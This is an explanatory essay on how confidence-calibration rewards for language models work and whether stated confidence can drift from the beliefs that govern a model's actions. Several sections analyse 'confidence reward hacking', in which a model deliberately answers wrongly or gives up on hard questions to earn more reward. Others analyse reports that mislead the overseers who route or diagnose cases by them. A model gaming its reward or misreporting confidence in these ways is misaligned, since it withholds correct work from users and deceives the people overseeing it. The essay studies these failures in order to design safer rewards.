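# Can trained confidence reports drift apart from the beliefs that drive an AI's actions?

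## What it means for a confidence report to drift from a belief

Language models are computer programs that generate text, and they power both chatbots and the AI agents that carry out tasks with software. When a model answers a factual question, it can also state how likely its answer is to be right, for instance "70%". This number is its stated confidence, also called verbal or verbalized confidence. Developers increasingly train models to state their confidence because models express falsehoods in the same assured tone as facts, and readers need some way to tell which answers to check.

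Training makes a model likely to write a particular confidence number, but the same estimate may not determine what the model does next. Stated confidence is the number the model writes. Acting belief is the degree of belief that best explains what the model does, such as answering, declining to answer or placing a bet. Frequency is how often the model's answers turn out right. Drift is a growing mismatch between stated confidence and acting belief. Since this definition doesn't involve frequency, a report can drift even while it becomes more accurate.

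"Belief" has a deliberately thin meaning here, one that does not depend on whether a language model has an inner life. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) hold that a subjective probability has testable content only if it bears on what the agent does, and they build formal tests of belief reports on that premise. They also distinguish two failures. A decision maker can sincerely hold a badly wrong belief and act on it, or a model can state a probability that has little to do with whatever governs its decisions. They suggest that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) might cause the second failure.

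### How a model learns to state a number

A model first learns to predict the next token, or piece of text, across a huge collection of documents. Developers then often apply reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and scoring. The model produces several responses to the same question, with some randomness in each. A program checks each response against the known answer and assigns it a number, the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal weights so that responses with a high reward become more likely and the rest less likely. In the widely used algorithm GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reward is high if it is above the average for that question's responses. The reward sets the direction and size of the adjustment, and the model does not receive it in any ordinary sense.

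The standard reward for questions with checkable answers is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. As Damani, Puri and colleagues point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), this gives a lucky guess the same reward as a well-founded answer. It also scores a wrong answer no lower than declining to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare this to an exam that gives no credit for blanks, so any guess is better than leaving the line empty. A model trained under such a reward gains nothing by expressing doubt. One remedy is to base part of the reward on the model's stated confidence.

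A model will give a number for its confidence when asked. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) uses a separate query after the answer to ask for an integer from 0 to 100 "based on how likely your answer is to be correct". Damani and colleagues have the model write its answer and its confidence in separate tagged fields of one response. The numbers tend to be coarse. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) tested a model trained by the method of Damani and colleagues and found that it reported only multiples of 0.1, although the prompt allowed any number of decimals.

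Scoring the number is harder than asking for it, since nobody can observe the "true" probability behind a single answer. Calibration gets round this by looking at groups. A model is calibrated if stated confidence agrees with frequency: of the answers it gives at 70%, about 70% are right. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, write the ideal as

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{stated confidence} = x) = x \quad \text{for every } x \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

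Researchers sort answers into bins by stated confidence and, for each bin, measure the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which calibration does not measure. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

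For training, one needs a score that applies to each answer as it comes. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability $q$ and the outcome $y$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = (q - y)^2.$$

A lower score is better, so a trainer rewards the model with the negative of the score. If the true chance of being right is $p$ and the model reports $q$, the expected score is $p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$, which rearranges to $p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$. The report doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when $q = p$, so the model does best by reporting the true probability. A reward for probability reports with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

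Many natural-looking penalties lack the property. One example is the unsquared distance between $q$ and $y$. If the true chance is 60%, the average penalty is 0.48 for stating 60% and only 0.40 for stating 100%, so training with this penalty would teach a model to exaggerate.

### Where the reward lands

Developers attach the confidence reward to the model's output in different ways, and the choice matters for drift. Damani and colleagues use one reward for everything, the correctness reward minus the Brier score:

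$$R = y - (q - y)^2.$$

A right answer scores 1 at 100% confidence and 0.84 at 60%. A wrong answer scores −0.36 at 60% and −1 at 100%. Because the entire response shares this one score, the update that improves the confidence report also affects the reasoning and the answer. A badly designed combined reward of this kind can even reward a model for deliberately answering wrongly with low confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this hazard confidence reward hacking in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*.

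*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses separate rewards to train a model's answers and its confidence reports. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then a confidence. The correctness reward applies only to the tokens before the marker, and a second reward applies only to the tokens after it. The second reward increases as the stated confidence gets closer to a target, which combines whether this answer was right with the share of right answers in a group of the model's answers to the same question. The separation is limited because both rewards change the weights of the same network.

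In a third design, the model reports its confidence after it has finished answering. Bani-Harouni and colleagues have the model produce an answer, freeze it, and feed it back with the question. The model then generates only a confidence from 0 to 10, and only this number is rewarded, using a proper scoring rule based on logarithms instead of squares. The report can also be in words. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned a model on 770 short dialogues in which a user asks a factual question and then asks whether the previous response was true. In half of them, the first answer is false and the second admits it. The model learns by imitating these examples, without any reward. Because it is trained on the first answers as well as the admissions, it learns to make some errors as well as to admit them.

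A report channel is the part of a model's output that carries its self-report, when developers prompt, reward or update that report separately from the answer. These designs can miss drift because they all check the report against whether the answer was right, and none checks it against how the model acts on its uncertainty, for example whether it abstains when errors are heavily penalized. A report can therefore earn the best possible score even if something other than the reported confidence determines whether the model answers.

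### A hundred questions

Suppose a model faces 100 questions and knows which 60 it can answer. In a first round, it must answer all of them and state its confidence in each answer. It gets 60 right and states 60% confidence for all 100, so its calibration is perfect.

In a second round, the model gets the same questions but may abstain. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and abstaining earns 0. If the model has a chance $c$ of being right, its expected score for answering is $c - 4(1-c) = 5c - 4$, which is positive only when $c$ is above 80%. For any penalty $\lambda$, the threshold is $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to work out when a model should abstain. He et al. start from the threshold instead. A user names a required accuracy $p$, and the error penalty is set to $p/(1-p)$ so that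 the expected score for answering is positive only when the chance of being right is above $p$.

How the model fares depends on what drives its choice.

| What governs the choice to answer | Answers given | Right | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stated 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Knowledge of which 60 it can answer | 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Neither: it answers everything | 100 | 60 | 40 | −100 |

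Calibration cannot distinguish these models because it depends only on first-round reports and outcomes, which are identical. Discrimination cannot distinguish them either, since a constant report gives an AUROC of 0.5 in every row. The Brier score also averages 0.24 in every row. That is worse than the reports could achieve, because a model that stated 100% on the 60 questions it knows and 0% on the others would score a perfect 0. But a model that could not tell which of its answers were good, and honestly stated 60% throughout, would also score 0.24. Only the second round shows which models know more than they report.

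The example so far shows a mismatch at one moment, but the model in the bottom row could have drifted into that mismatch during confidence training. In this scenario, the model initially states 95% confidence on every question and answers them all. It is badly overconfident, with a calibration gap of 35 points, but its behavior matches its reports because 95% is above the 80% threshold. Training then lowers its stated confidence to 60%, but it keeps answering every question. The calibration gap falls to zero and the Brier score improves from about 0.36 to 0.24, so the training succeeds by the usual measures. However, the model now answers 100 questions on which its stated confidence is below the threshold.

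Inferring a belief from that behaviour requires care, because a model that answers everything may be acting on a high confidence that it no longer states, or it may be ignoring the penalty. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their method, since a model's internal probability could fit its decisions well even where its stated probability does not.

Varying the stakes helps, because a model that acts on some estimate should switch from answering to abstaining at a definite point. He and colleagues trained a model to abstain according to a target in the prompt, without giving a confidence number, and then inferred a rough profile of its confidence from how often it abstained. For instance, they treat the share of questions it declines at a target of 70% as the share on which its implicit confidence is below 70%. This describes the model's behaviour across many questions, and they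 do not assume that it has a single hidden confidence for each one. Switching points also appear when the prompt sets no target. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o abstained half the time when its confidence, computed from its token probabilities, was 77%.

### Who relies on the number

People tend to take an AI's confidence at face value at first. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 participants judge whether a simulated AI was right from its stated confidence alone. When the AI was overconfident, participants initially accepted 62% of its wrong answers. After about 40 rounds with immediate feedback, they accepted 19%. Users can evidently learn to discount a steady bias, but only if they find out each time whether the AI was right, which they often don't outside a laboratory. Practice would not help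 with the flat 60% in the example, because it leaves out the information the user needs.

For someone who only reads an answer and the number beside it, calibration and discrimination matter most, and a gap between the number and the model's conduct may do no harm. That changes when the number is used to decide who handles a case. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) describes a safeguard for AI agents that prescribe drugs, in which the agent halts and passes a case to a clinician when its confidence falls below a threshold. The result depends on which confidence is compared with the threshold. An outside rule that applies an 80% threshold to the stated numbers would send all 100 cases in the example to the clinician. If the agent itself decides when to halt, the clinician might see 40 cases or none, and the stated 60% isn't enough to tell which.

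Human reviewers also can't be relied on to catch the AI's errors. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), human reviewers received 122 low-confidence items, 76 of which the AI had gotten wrong. When reviewers saw the model's output directly, they adopted its wrong answers more often than not. If review misses that many errors, it matters a lot whether the signal used to route cases to reviewers selects the right ones.

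Overseers also use reported confidence to explain and predict what a system does. Yamin and colleagues give the example of a medical agent that fails to ask a patient follow-up questions. The agent may be too sure of its diagnosis, or it may be weighing the burden that more questions put on the patient. These faults need different fixes, and a developer could use the agent's reported probability to decide between them. But if the agent reports 60% while acting on a much higher probability, the developer would conclude that it isn't overconfident and try to fix the wrong fault.

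## Theory: rewarding confidence without changing the answer

A confidence reward trains a model to predict whether its own answer is right, but the model also controls that answer. It can therefore earn the reward by making the answer easier to predict. *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2026) analyzes the same problem in experiments with people. In one example, a subject doesn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question but can see that one of the options is wrong. If the experimenter pays for an accurate confidence report, the subject can collect the payment by choosing that option and reporting that it is wrong.

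This is hedging, which means adjusting the report or the action so that one compensates for the other or raises its payment. People may hedge to insure themselves against bad luck, or they may fail on purpose because failure is easier to predict than success. The usual remedy for hedging as insurance does not prevent deliberate failure.

### Insurance and deliberate error

Suppose a subject has a bet that pays her 10 dollars if a team wins, and she thinks the team has a 60% chance. An experimenter asks her to report that chance and pays her 10 dollars times one minus the squared error of her report. If she says 60%, she ends up with 18.40 dollars after a win and 6.40 after a loss. If she says 40%, she gets 16.40 or 8.40. The false report costs her 40 cents on average, but it narrows the gap between the two outcomes from 12 dollars to 8. A risk-averse person may well accept that trade, and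 the experimenter would record a belief the subject doesn't hold.

Tsakas (2021) states in *Identification of misreported beliefs* that, in general, a scoring rule identifies a belief only if the reporter has no other stake in the outcome. If the rule pays in money, the reporter must also be indifferent to risk. Experimenters therefore often pay for just one of the two tasks, chosen at random, so that the subject can't use one payment to hedge against the other. They may also pay in chances of winning a fixed prize, which keeps risk aversion from affecting the report.

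Even with both precautions, a subject can earn more by answering wrongly on purpose. Suppose the subject's best answer to a question has a 30% chance of being right, and another option is certainly wrong. The experimenter tosses a coin and pays 10 dollars for a right answer if it lands heads, or up to 20 dollars for the confidence report, by the same squared-error formula, if it lands tails. Giving the best answer and reporting 30% confidence earns 9.40 dollars on average, while choosing the wrong option and reporting zero confidence earns 10. The coin toss halves the expected payment for both the answer and the report, so it can't change which strategy is better.

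Random payment works when the subject's actions don't change the belief question, as with "Will it rain?". It fails for "Is your answer correct?" because the subject's choice of answer determines which event she forecasts. Pęski and Stewart find the same problem in a 2007 experiment by Niederle and Vesterlund, in which subjects did arithmetic in groups of four and earned a bonus for correctly guessing their own rank. When only the winner was paid for the arithmetic, a subject with little hope of winning could do badly on purpose and guess last place to earn the bonus.

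Deliberate error is the more relevant hazard for language models. Reinforcement learning normally aims at a high average reward, so a steadier reward has no value in itself. Confidence reward hacking, as Tan and colleagues call it, is deliberate error by a trained model.

### Which questions are safe to reward

In Pęski and Stewart's model, a subject has a belief $p$ about an unknown state $\theta$ and chooses an action $a$, which pays $u(a,\theta)$. The experimenter then asks for the expected value of some quantity $X(a,\theta)$. For a confidence question, $X$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if wrong, so its expected value is the probability of being right. The subject reports a number $r$ and receives a total payment of $V(r,a,\theta)$ for the action and the report.

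The rewards meet the no-hedging condition if, for every possible belief,

$$\arg\max_{(r,a)} \mathbb{E}_p V(r,a,\theta) = \{(\mathbb{E}_p X(a,\theta),\, a) : a \text{ maximizes } \mathbb{E}_p u(a,\theta)\}.$$

In words, the subject does best by choosing an action that would be optimal if no report were requested, and then reporting their true expectation. If no payment $V$ achieves this, the experimenter cannot honestly tell subjects that they will maximize their earnings by answering well and reporting truthfully.

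Whether such a payment exists depends on how the question relates to the original payoff. Pęski and Stewart call a question aligned with the payoff if it has the form

$$X(a,\theta) = \gamma(a)\,[u(a,\theta) + d(\theta)] + \kappa(a), \qquad \gamma(a) \neq 0.$$

The term $d(\theta)$ is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action is best. $\gamma(a)$ and $\kappa(a)$ only rescale and shift the number. An aligned question therefore amounts to "How much do you expect to earn?" in different units. Questions that don't depend on the action are also aligned.

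The question "Is your answer correct?" is aligned when a right answer pays a fixed sum and a wrong one pays nothing, because the probability of being right then equals expected earnings divided by that sum. Pęski and Stewart prove that every aligned question has a safe payment, and they build one from the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism, a standard tool of experimental economics. The subject states a probability $r$ that the answer is right, and a computer draws a random number $z$ between 0 and 1. When $r$ is at least $z$, the subject wins a prize if the answer is right. Otherwise, the subject wins the prize with probability $z$, whether or not the answer is right.

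A truthful subject whose answer has probability $q$ of being right wins the prize with probability $(1+q^2)/2$. That is 50% for an answer with no chance of being right, 54.5% for one with a 30% chance and 90.5% for one with a 90% chance, so the subject does best by giving the most probable answer. If the chance of winning is instead one minus the squared error, a truthful subject wins with probability 100% after an answer with no chance of being right and only 79% after one with a 30% chance. Both payments make honest reporting optimal once the answer is fixed, but the second can favor a less probable answer. Alignment means that a safe payment exists, but a proper scoring rule still has to be checked for whether it changes which answer is best to give.

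In multiple-choice problems with at least four options, alignment is also necessary. When a subject is torn between two answers, a payment for the report that favored one would break the tie, and it would also change the choice of subjects who slightly preferred the other. So the payments after a truthful report must be equal at every belief where the two answers tie, which restricts how the questions asked after those answers can differ. Since any two options can tie for best, this restriction applies to every pair, and the restrictions on different pairs must be consistent with one another. Under a mild condition on the payoffs, only aligned questions satisfy all these restrictions.

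Partial credit is enough to break alignment. Suppose the answer is a whole number from 1 to 10, and an exact answer earns one point while a neighboring number earns half a point. A subject assigns probabilities of 35%, 30% and 35% to the numbers 3, 4 and 5. Guessing 4 earns 0.65 points on average and guessing 3 earns only 0.50, but 3 is more likely to be exactly right. A bonus that grows with the chance of being exactly right therefore favors 3, the worse guess. A small bonus wouldn't change the subject's choice in this example, but it would for beliefs that give the two guesses nearly equal average points. Pęski and Stewart show that no payment avoids this distortion for every belief.

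Asking whether a score exceeds a cutoff fails for a similar reason. In one of the paper's examples, a test asks the same question four times, with four options each time. If the most likely option has a 40% chance of being right, choosing it every time gives an expected score of 1.6 but only a 40% chance of scoring above zero. Choosing each option once gives a score of exactly 1, so the subject can state with certainty that the score is above zero. Rewarding that report can make the worse strategy more profitable. Asking for the expected score is safe. So is asking for the expected improvement from the first half of a test to the second, if the payment for the report is small enough relative to the payment for the test.

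These limits apply when the experimenter asks for a single number. If subjects could report a probability for every possible state, the question would no longer need to depend on their action. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) partly do this in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*. They train models to list several answers with a confidence for each, but the model still chooses which answers to list.

### Correctness minus squared error

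The combined reward that Damani and colleagues use in RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), $R = y - (q-y)^2$, passes the test. Their theorem shows that, at the optimum, a model does not sacrifice correctness for a smaller squared error. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals the probability $p$ that the answer is right. Among answers with truthful confidence, the expected reward is highest for the one most likely to be right.

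Both parts follow from one line of algebra. Since $y$ is either 0 or 1, the reward equals $2qy - q^2$, and its expected value is

$$2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The second term is zero when the report is truthful. What remains is $p^2$, which grows with the chance of being right.

The same algebra connects RLCR with the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism. Averaged over the random draw, a subject who states $q$ wins the prize with probability $qy + (1-q^2)/2$, which equals $(1+R)/2$. This probability differs from the RLCR reward $R$ only by a constant and a positive scale factor, so both methods create the same incentives for anyone who maximizes expected reward.

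Damani and colleagues also prove a more general version. Let a right answer earn $\lambda$ and let $S(q,y)$ be the penalty from a proper scoring rule. The reward $\lambda y - S(q,y)$ then favors the most probable answer if and only if

$$S(p,1) - S(p,0) \leq \lambda \quad \text{for every } p.$$

The left side is the extra penalty for being right rather than wrong at the same stated confidence $p$. For the Brier score it is $1-2p$, which approaches 1 as $p$ approaches zero. RLCR sets $\lambda$ to 1, so it only just meets the condition.

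A model has little incentive to report its confidence precisely once the report is close to the true probability, because an error of five percentage points lowers the expected reward by only 0.0025. Tan and colleagues prove that a model limited to certain confidence values, such as rounded ones, still does best by reporting the nearest allowed value above or below the true probability.

### When a deliberate error pays

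Tan and colleagues let the reward for correctness itself vary with confidence. A right answer with stated confidence $c$ earns $f(c)$, and a wrong one earns $g(c)$. They set three requirements. Interpretability means higher confidence raises the reward for a right answer and lowers it for a wrong one. Proper scoring means stating the true probability is optimal. Best effort means a truthful model earns more when its chance of being right is higher.

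For smooth functions, they show that a reward meets the weak form of all three requirements exactly when

$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1} = \frac{g'(c)}{c} \leq 0 \quad \text{for every } c, \qquad \text{and} \qquad f(0^+) \geq g(0^+).$$

Proper scoring requires that, at the true probability, a small change in the report leave the expected reward unchanged, which gives the equality $c f'(c) + (1-c) g'(c) = 0$. The sign condition makes $f$ rise and $g$ fall. The final inequality compares the two rewards as confidence approaches zero, and it ensures best effort. A truthful model's expected reward is $cf(c) + (1-c)g(c)$, which has slope $f(c) - g(c)$. This gap widens as confidence rises, so it is enough to check it as confidence approaches zero.

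For answers that are simply right or wrong, the no-hedging condition thus means that the designer, besides using a proper scoring rule, must never reward a right answer less than a wrong one with the same stated confidence. The ordinary reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one satisfies the weak form, since it gives a model no reason to err on purpose, but it also gives no reason to report confidence truthfully.

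Now suppose the designer multiplies the Brier penalty by a weight $k$. An honest attempt with chance $p$ of being correct has an expected reward of $p - kp(1-p)$. At a 30% chance, that is $0.30 - 0.21 = 0.09$ with weight 1 and $0.30 - 0.42 = -0.12$ with weight 2. A deliberate error reported with zero confidence earns nothing for correctness and incurs no penalty, so its reward is 0 under both weights. To maximize expected reward, the model should therefore try when the weight is 1 but fail on purpose when it is 2.

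| Chance of being right | Honest attempt, Brier weight 1 | Honest attempt, Brier weight 2 | Honest attempt, log score | Deliberate error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0 |

With weight 2, a certain failure earns a higher expected reward than trying to answer correctly on every question where the chance of being right is below 50%. This gives the model a reason to give up on hard questions while still trying on easy ones. Tan and colleagues warn that developers may miss this if overall accuracy rises during training, and their experiments produced selective losses of this kind. A reward made of the Brier score alone is worse, because a certain failure then earns more on average than any answer with less than a 100% chance of being right.

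The log column in the table adds 1 point for a right answer to the logarithmic score, which is $\ln c$ after a right answer and $\ln(1-c)$ after a wrong one. An attempt breaks even at about a 65% chance of being right. Raising the reward for correctness lowers that break-even point but never removes it. With 5 points for a right answer, an attempt with a 0.5% chance is still worth about −0.006. This is because $\ln c$ falls without limit as confidence approaches zero, so at low enough confidence a right answer always earns less than a wrong one.

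A designer can repair the log score by limiting how low the stated confidence can go. In one of Tan and colleagues' versions, the lowest value is 1 in 202, and the log score has a weight of about 0.19. Deliberate error would increase the reward only at confidences below 1 in 203, which the model cannot state. Bani-Harouni and colleagues instead freeze the answer before rewarding the confidence report. This also avoids the direct incentive to answer wrongly, because a worse answer can no longer raise the reward for that report.

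### Rewards that also grade style or helpfulness

Tan and colleagues' theory covers only answers that are entirely right or entirely wrong, and they leave partial credit to future work. Developers often reward more than correctness, so applying these results to rewards that also grade style or helpfulness is an inference.

When a model reports its confidence truthfully, RLCR gives an answer an expected reward of $p^2$ instead of $p$, where $p$ is the answer's chance of being right. Squaring keeps the answers in the same order, so the best answer stays the same when correctness is the only goal, but squaring changes the differences in reward between answers. Raising the chance of being right by 20 percentage points always adds 0.20 to the ordinary correctness reward. Under RLCR, it adds 0.08 when the chance goes from 10% to 30% and 0.32 when it goes from 70% to 90%. These differences affect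 the model's choice when it can trade correctness against something else.

Suppose one answer has a 30% chance of being right and a style score of 0.30, while another has a 10% chance and a style score of 0.48. Without a confidence reward, the first scores 0.60 and the second 0.58. Subtracting the expected squared error leaves 0.39 for the first and 0.49 for the second. The confidence reward therefore changes the preferred answer to the second, which is better written but also more predictably wrong.

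A safe reward still exists if the style score $s$ is known for each answer, because the score then only shifts the expected total and "Is your answer correct?" remains aligned. For nonnegative scores, one such reward is $(y+s)^2 - (q-y)^2$. Its expected value under a truthful report is $(p+s)^2$, which ranks the answers in the same order as their original expected total. In the example, this value is 0.36 for the first answer and 0.34 for the second.

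A grader's verdict on helpfulness is harder to predict. If it depends on facts or preferences the model is uncertain about, the situation resembles partial credit, and there may be no reward for reported correctness that is safe at every belief. Pęski and Stewart's impossibility result assumes a finite set of options and sufficiently independent payoffs, so it does not settle whether such a reward exists for open-ended text. Their theory suggests asking the model for its expected total reward, which is always an aligned question, but a user would learn less from that number about whether the answer is true.

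### Averaging over penalties

The same confidence reward can be derived from the choice between answering and abstaining. Kalai and colleagues propose exams with the error penalty described earlier, set at $t/(1-t)$ so that answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above $t$. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns this scoring rule into a reward for a stated confidence number, as part of an approach called behavioral calibration.

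The model gives an answer and a confidence $c$. For each threshold $t$ between 0 and 1, a fixed rule counts the answer as given if $c$ is at least $t$ and as withheld if $c$ is below $t$. The reward is the average payoff over all thresholds. Because the penalty $t/(1-t)$ grows without limit, Wu and colleagues first rescale the payoffs at each threshold to 1 for a right answer, $2t-1$ for abstaining and $-1$ for a wrong answer. This leaves the best choice at each threshold unchanged. If all thresholds have equal weight, the average is

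$$\int_0^c (2y-1)\,dt + \int_c^1 (2t-1)\,dt = 2cy - c^2 = y - (c-y)^2.$$

This is exactly the RLCR reward. At a stated confidence of 30%, for example, the rule is to answer at thresholds up to 30% and abstain at higher ones. The average payoff is then 0.51 if the answer is right and −0.09 if it is wrong.

Averaging the original payoffs without rescaling gives a different reward, $c$ for a right answer and $c + \ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. A wrong answer at 99% confidence now gets about −3.6, compared with −0.98 under RLCR. This penalty also has no limit, but a model never gains by answering wrong on purpose. The penalty is unlimited only for wrong answers given with high confidence, whereas the log score also has an unlimited penalty for right answers given with low confidence.

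Tan and colleagues prove that any nonnegative weighting of the thresholds gives a reward that meets the weak requirements, provided that the averages are finite. They also prove that every reward that meets these requirements is such an average, apart from constants added for right and wrong answers, where the constant for right answers must be at least as large as the one for wrong answers. The weighting determines how much different mistakes in the report lower the expected reward. If the true chance is 50%, overstating it by 20 points lowers the expected reward by 0.055 under the unscaled average, while understating it by the same amount lowers it by 0.032. Under RLCR, both mistakes lower it by 0.04. Two safe rewards can therefore push an imperfectly trained model toward different reports even though they share the same optimum.

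The derivation links the stated number to a decision that the fixed rule makes, not the model. If a developer later uses the same rule to withhold answers, the number will determine which answers users see, and a calibrated number will make the rule's choices sensible on average. But the reward doesn't train the model to use the number when it decides for itself whether to answer, place a bet or search for more information.

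RLCR favors answering at every level of confidence. An attempt with truthful confidence $p$ has an expected reward of $p^2$, while a refusal that counts as a wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0. Even at a 1% chance of being right, an attempt has an expected reward of 0.0001, so training with this reward doesn't teach a model when to abstain.

Wu and colleagues first tried to train the decision directly. They put a random threshold in each prompt, stated the penalty for errors and let the model choose whether to answer. In preliminary tests with a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on competition mathematics, the refusal rate barely changed with the threshold. The model also refused too often when errors carried no penalty. They then trained the model's stated confidence instead and used the rule to decide whether to answer.

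## Theory: why an accurate report need not express the acting belief

A reward that meets the no-hedging condition favors choosing the answer most likely to be right and accurately stating how likely that is. It does not require the model to use the same internal estimate for both.

### The argument for drift

The RLCR reward, $y - (q-y)^2$, depends only on the stated confidence $q$ and the outcome $y$, not on the acting belief $b$. Two models that give the same answers and the same reports therefore earn the same reward, however much their acting beliefs differ. Ma and colleagues prove that, under a proper scoring rule, the best report for a question is, on average, the share of the model's answers to it that are right. That share is a fact about the model's record, which an outside observer with enough data could also learn.

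Any computation that predicts correctness can thus earn the confidence reward, even one that ignores the particular answer. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and a model gets 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right. If it reports 90% confidence on every easy question and 30% on every hard one, it is perfectly calibrated. Its AUROC is 0.81, and its Brier score is 0.15, compared with 0.24 for reporting 60% on every question. These scores are respectable, even though the reports reflect only the model's success rate at each level of difficulty.

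Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* that something like this happens in models that answer questions about images. They replaced parts of a model's written response and measured how much the distribution of its stated confidence changed. When they replaced the image description, the distribution hardly changed in about 40% of comparisons for an ordinary model and in 82–90% for a version trained for calibration. The two models needed somewhat different procedures, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Stated confidence that doesn't depend on the written description might still follow whatever drives the model's choices, which this experiment did not measure.

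An accurate report doesn't have to come from the model it describes. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, Qwen3-8B, on records of eight models' right and wrong answers. Qwen then predicted which of Llama3.1-8B's answers on a broad multiple-choice exam were right, with an AUROC of 0.89 and a calibration error of about two percentage points. Qwen had access to Llama's questions and responses but not to its internal states. If Llama learned to make the same predictions about its own answers, its reports would be accurate without drawing on anything that deserves to be called Llama's belief.

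The way developers apply the reward can weaken the connection further. Ma and colleagues separate the accuracy and calibration rewards because they regard the shared update in RLCR as a defect. They show that when an overconfident model's more confident responses are also more often right, the change that most improves accuracy conflicts with the change that most improves calibration. The model can lower its average confidence by giving those confident responses less often, but this also lowers its accuracy. Separate rewards remove this conflict, but they also remove any direct pressure on the answers to agree with the report.

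For comparison, *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) includes a design that keeps the training of answers and confidence fully separate. Reinforcement learning trains the answers on accuracy alone, while an extra output layer learns to predict whether each answer is right. That layer can go from useless to well calibrated without changing the answers or whatever governs them.

Suppose the acting belief is too high, as it may be in the earlier example of a model whose stated confidence falls from 95% to an accurate 60%. If the model still acts on 95%, its report and acting belief now differ by 35 points, which is exactly the error that training removed from the report. In general, once the report $q$ equals the true rate $p$, its mismatch with the acting belief $b$, $|q-b|$, equals that belief's own miscalibration, $|p-b|$. Calibrating the report therefore makes it drift from a miscalibrated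 acting belief unless that belief is corrected too.

Training on correctness may make that harder. Ma and colleagues prove that, unless the training objective includes a term that encourages variety, a model can maximize expected accuracy by putting all its probability on a single correct response. In one of their runs, reinforcement learning on correctness alone raised the average confidence computed from token probabilities from 0.88 to above 0.98, and overconfidence grew. Token probabilities are not the same as an acting belief, but if a model's choices depend on them, the answer reward and the confidence reward push those probabilities and the model's reported confidence apart.

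### The case for a shared estimate

The argument so far covers only what a reward permits. What training produces also depends on which solutions score best and which are easy to learn, and both factors give reasons to expect the report and the action to draw on the same estimate.

A proper scoring rule rewards sharpness as well as calibration. Among calibrated reports, the expected Brier score is the average of $p(1-p)$, which falls as the reports move toward 0 and 1. Suppose that on a quarter of the hard questions in the example, the model has an internal sign of having recalled the fact, and that it gets 90% of those questions right but only 10% of the other hard ones. A report that uses this sign improves the overall Brier score from 0.15 to 0.09. Training therefore favors reports that use all the information the model has about its own answers, including any that affects whether it answers.

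At its limit, this pull gives the report a property called decision-sufficiency, which means that once an observer knows the stated confidence, the model's action reveals nothing more about the truth. If the action revealed more, the report could have used the same information and scored better. But this argument covers only the information in the report. A model could use all its information to report 60% confidence and still answer as though its chance of being right were 95%. The confidence reward would not change that, because it doesn't depend on how the model turns its information into a decision.

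The strength of the pull depends on how much information a model has about its own success beyond what the question alone shows. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Some classifiers used that model's internal states as it read the question, and others used a different model's. On full test sets, the model's own states gave no clear advantage, largely because both models succeeded or both failed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. On questions where only one model succeeded, classifiers using the model's own states were about 5% better in factual tasks and no better in mathematics.

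Xiao and colleagues likewise found that Llama3-70B predicted its own success from the question alone about as well as Qwen2.5-72B did, with 77.6% accuracy against 78.2%. That comparison is weak evidence, since Llama gets about 78% of the questions right and always predicting success would be equally accurate. The stronger result from Ashuach and colleagues suggests that in mathematics an estimate of difficulty could earn nearly the whole reward. However, a report written after the answer can also use the reasoning that led to it, which their classifiers didn't have access to.

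We might also expect a shared estimate because the report and the answer come from one network. Even when developers apply the rewards to separate tokens, the model computes its report from internal states that also produced the answer, and using a signal that already exists there may be the easiest thing to learn. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model with a reward algebraically the same as RLCR's. Accuracy barely changed, from 34.5% to 35.8%, while the calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166. Reporting 35.8% confidence for every answer would have given a Brier score of 0.230, so the model learned more than its overall success rate, although part of the gain could reflect differences in difficulty between datasets. Guo and colleagues conclude from the model's internal states that training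 mostly sharpened an existing confidence signal and left the rest of the network's representations largely intact.

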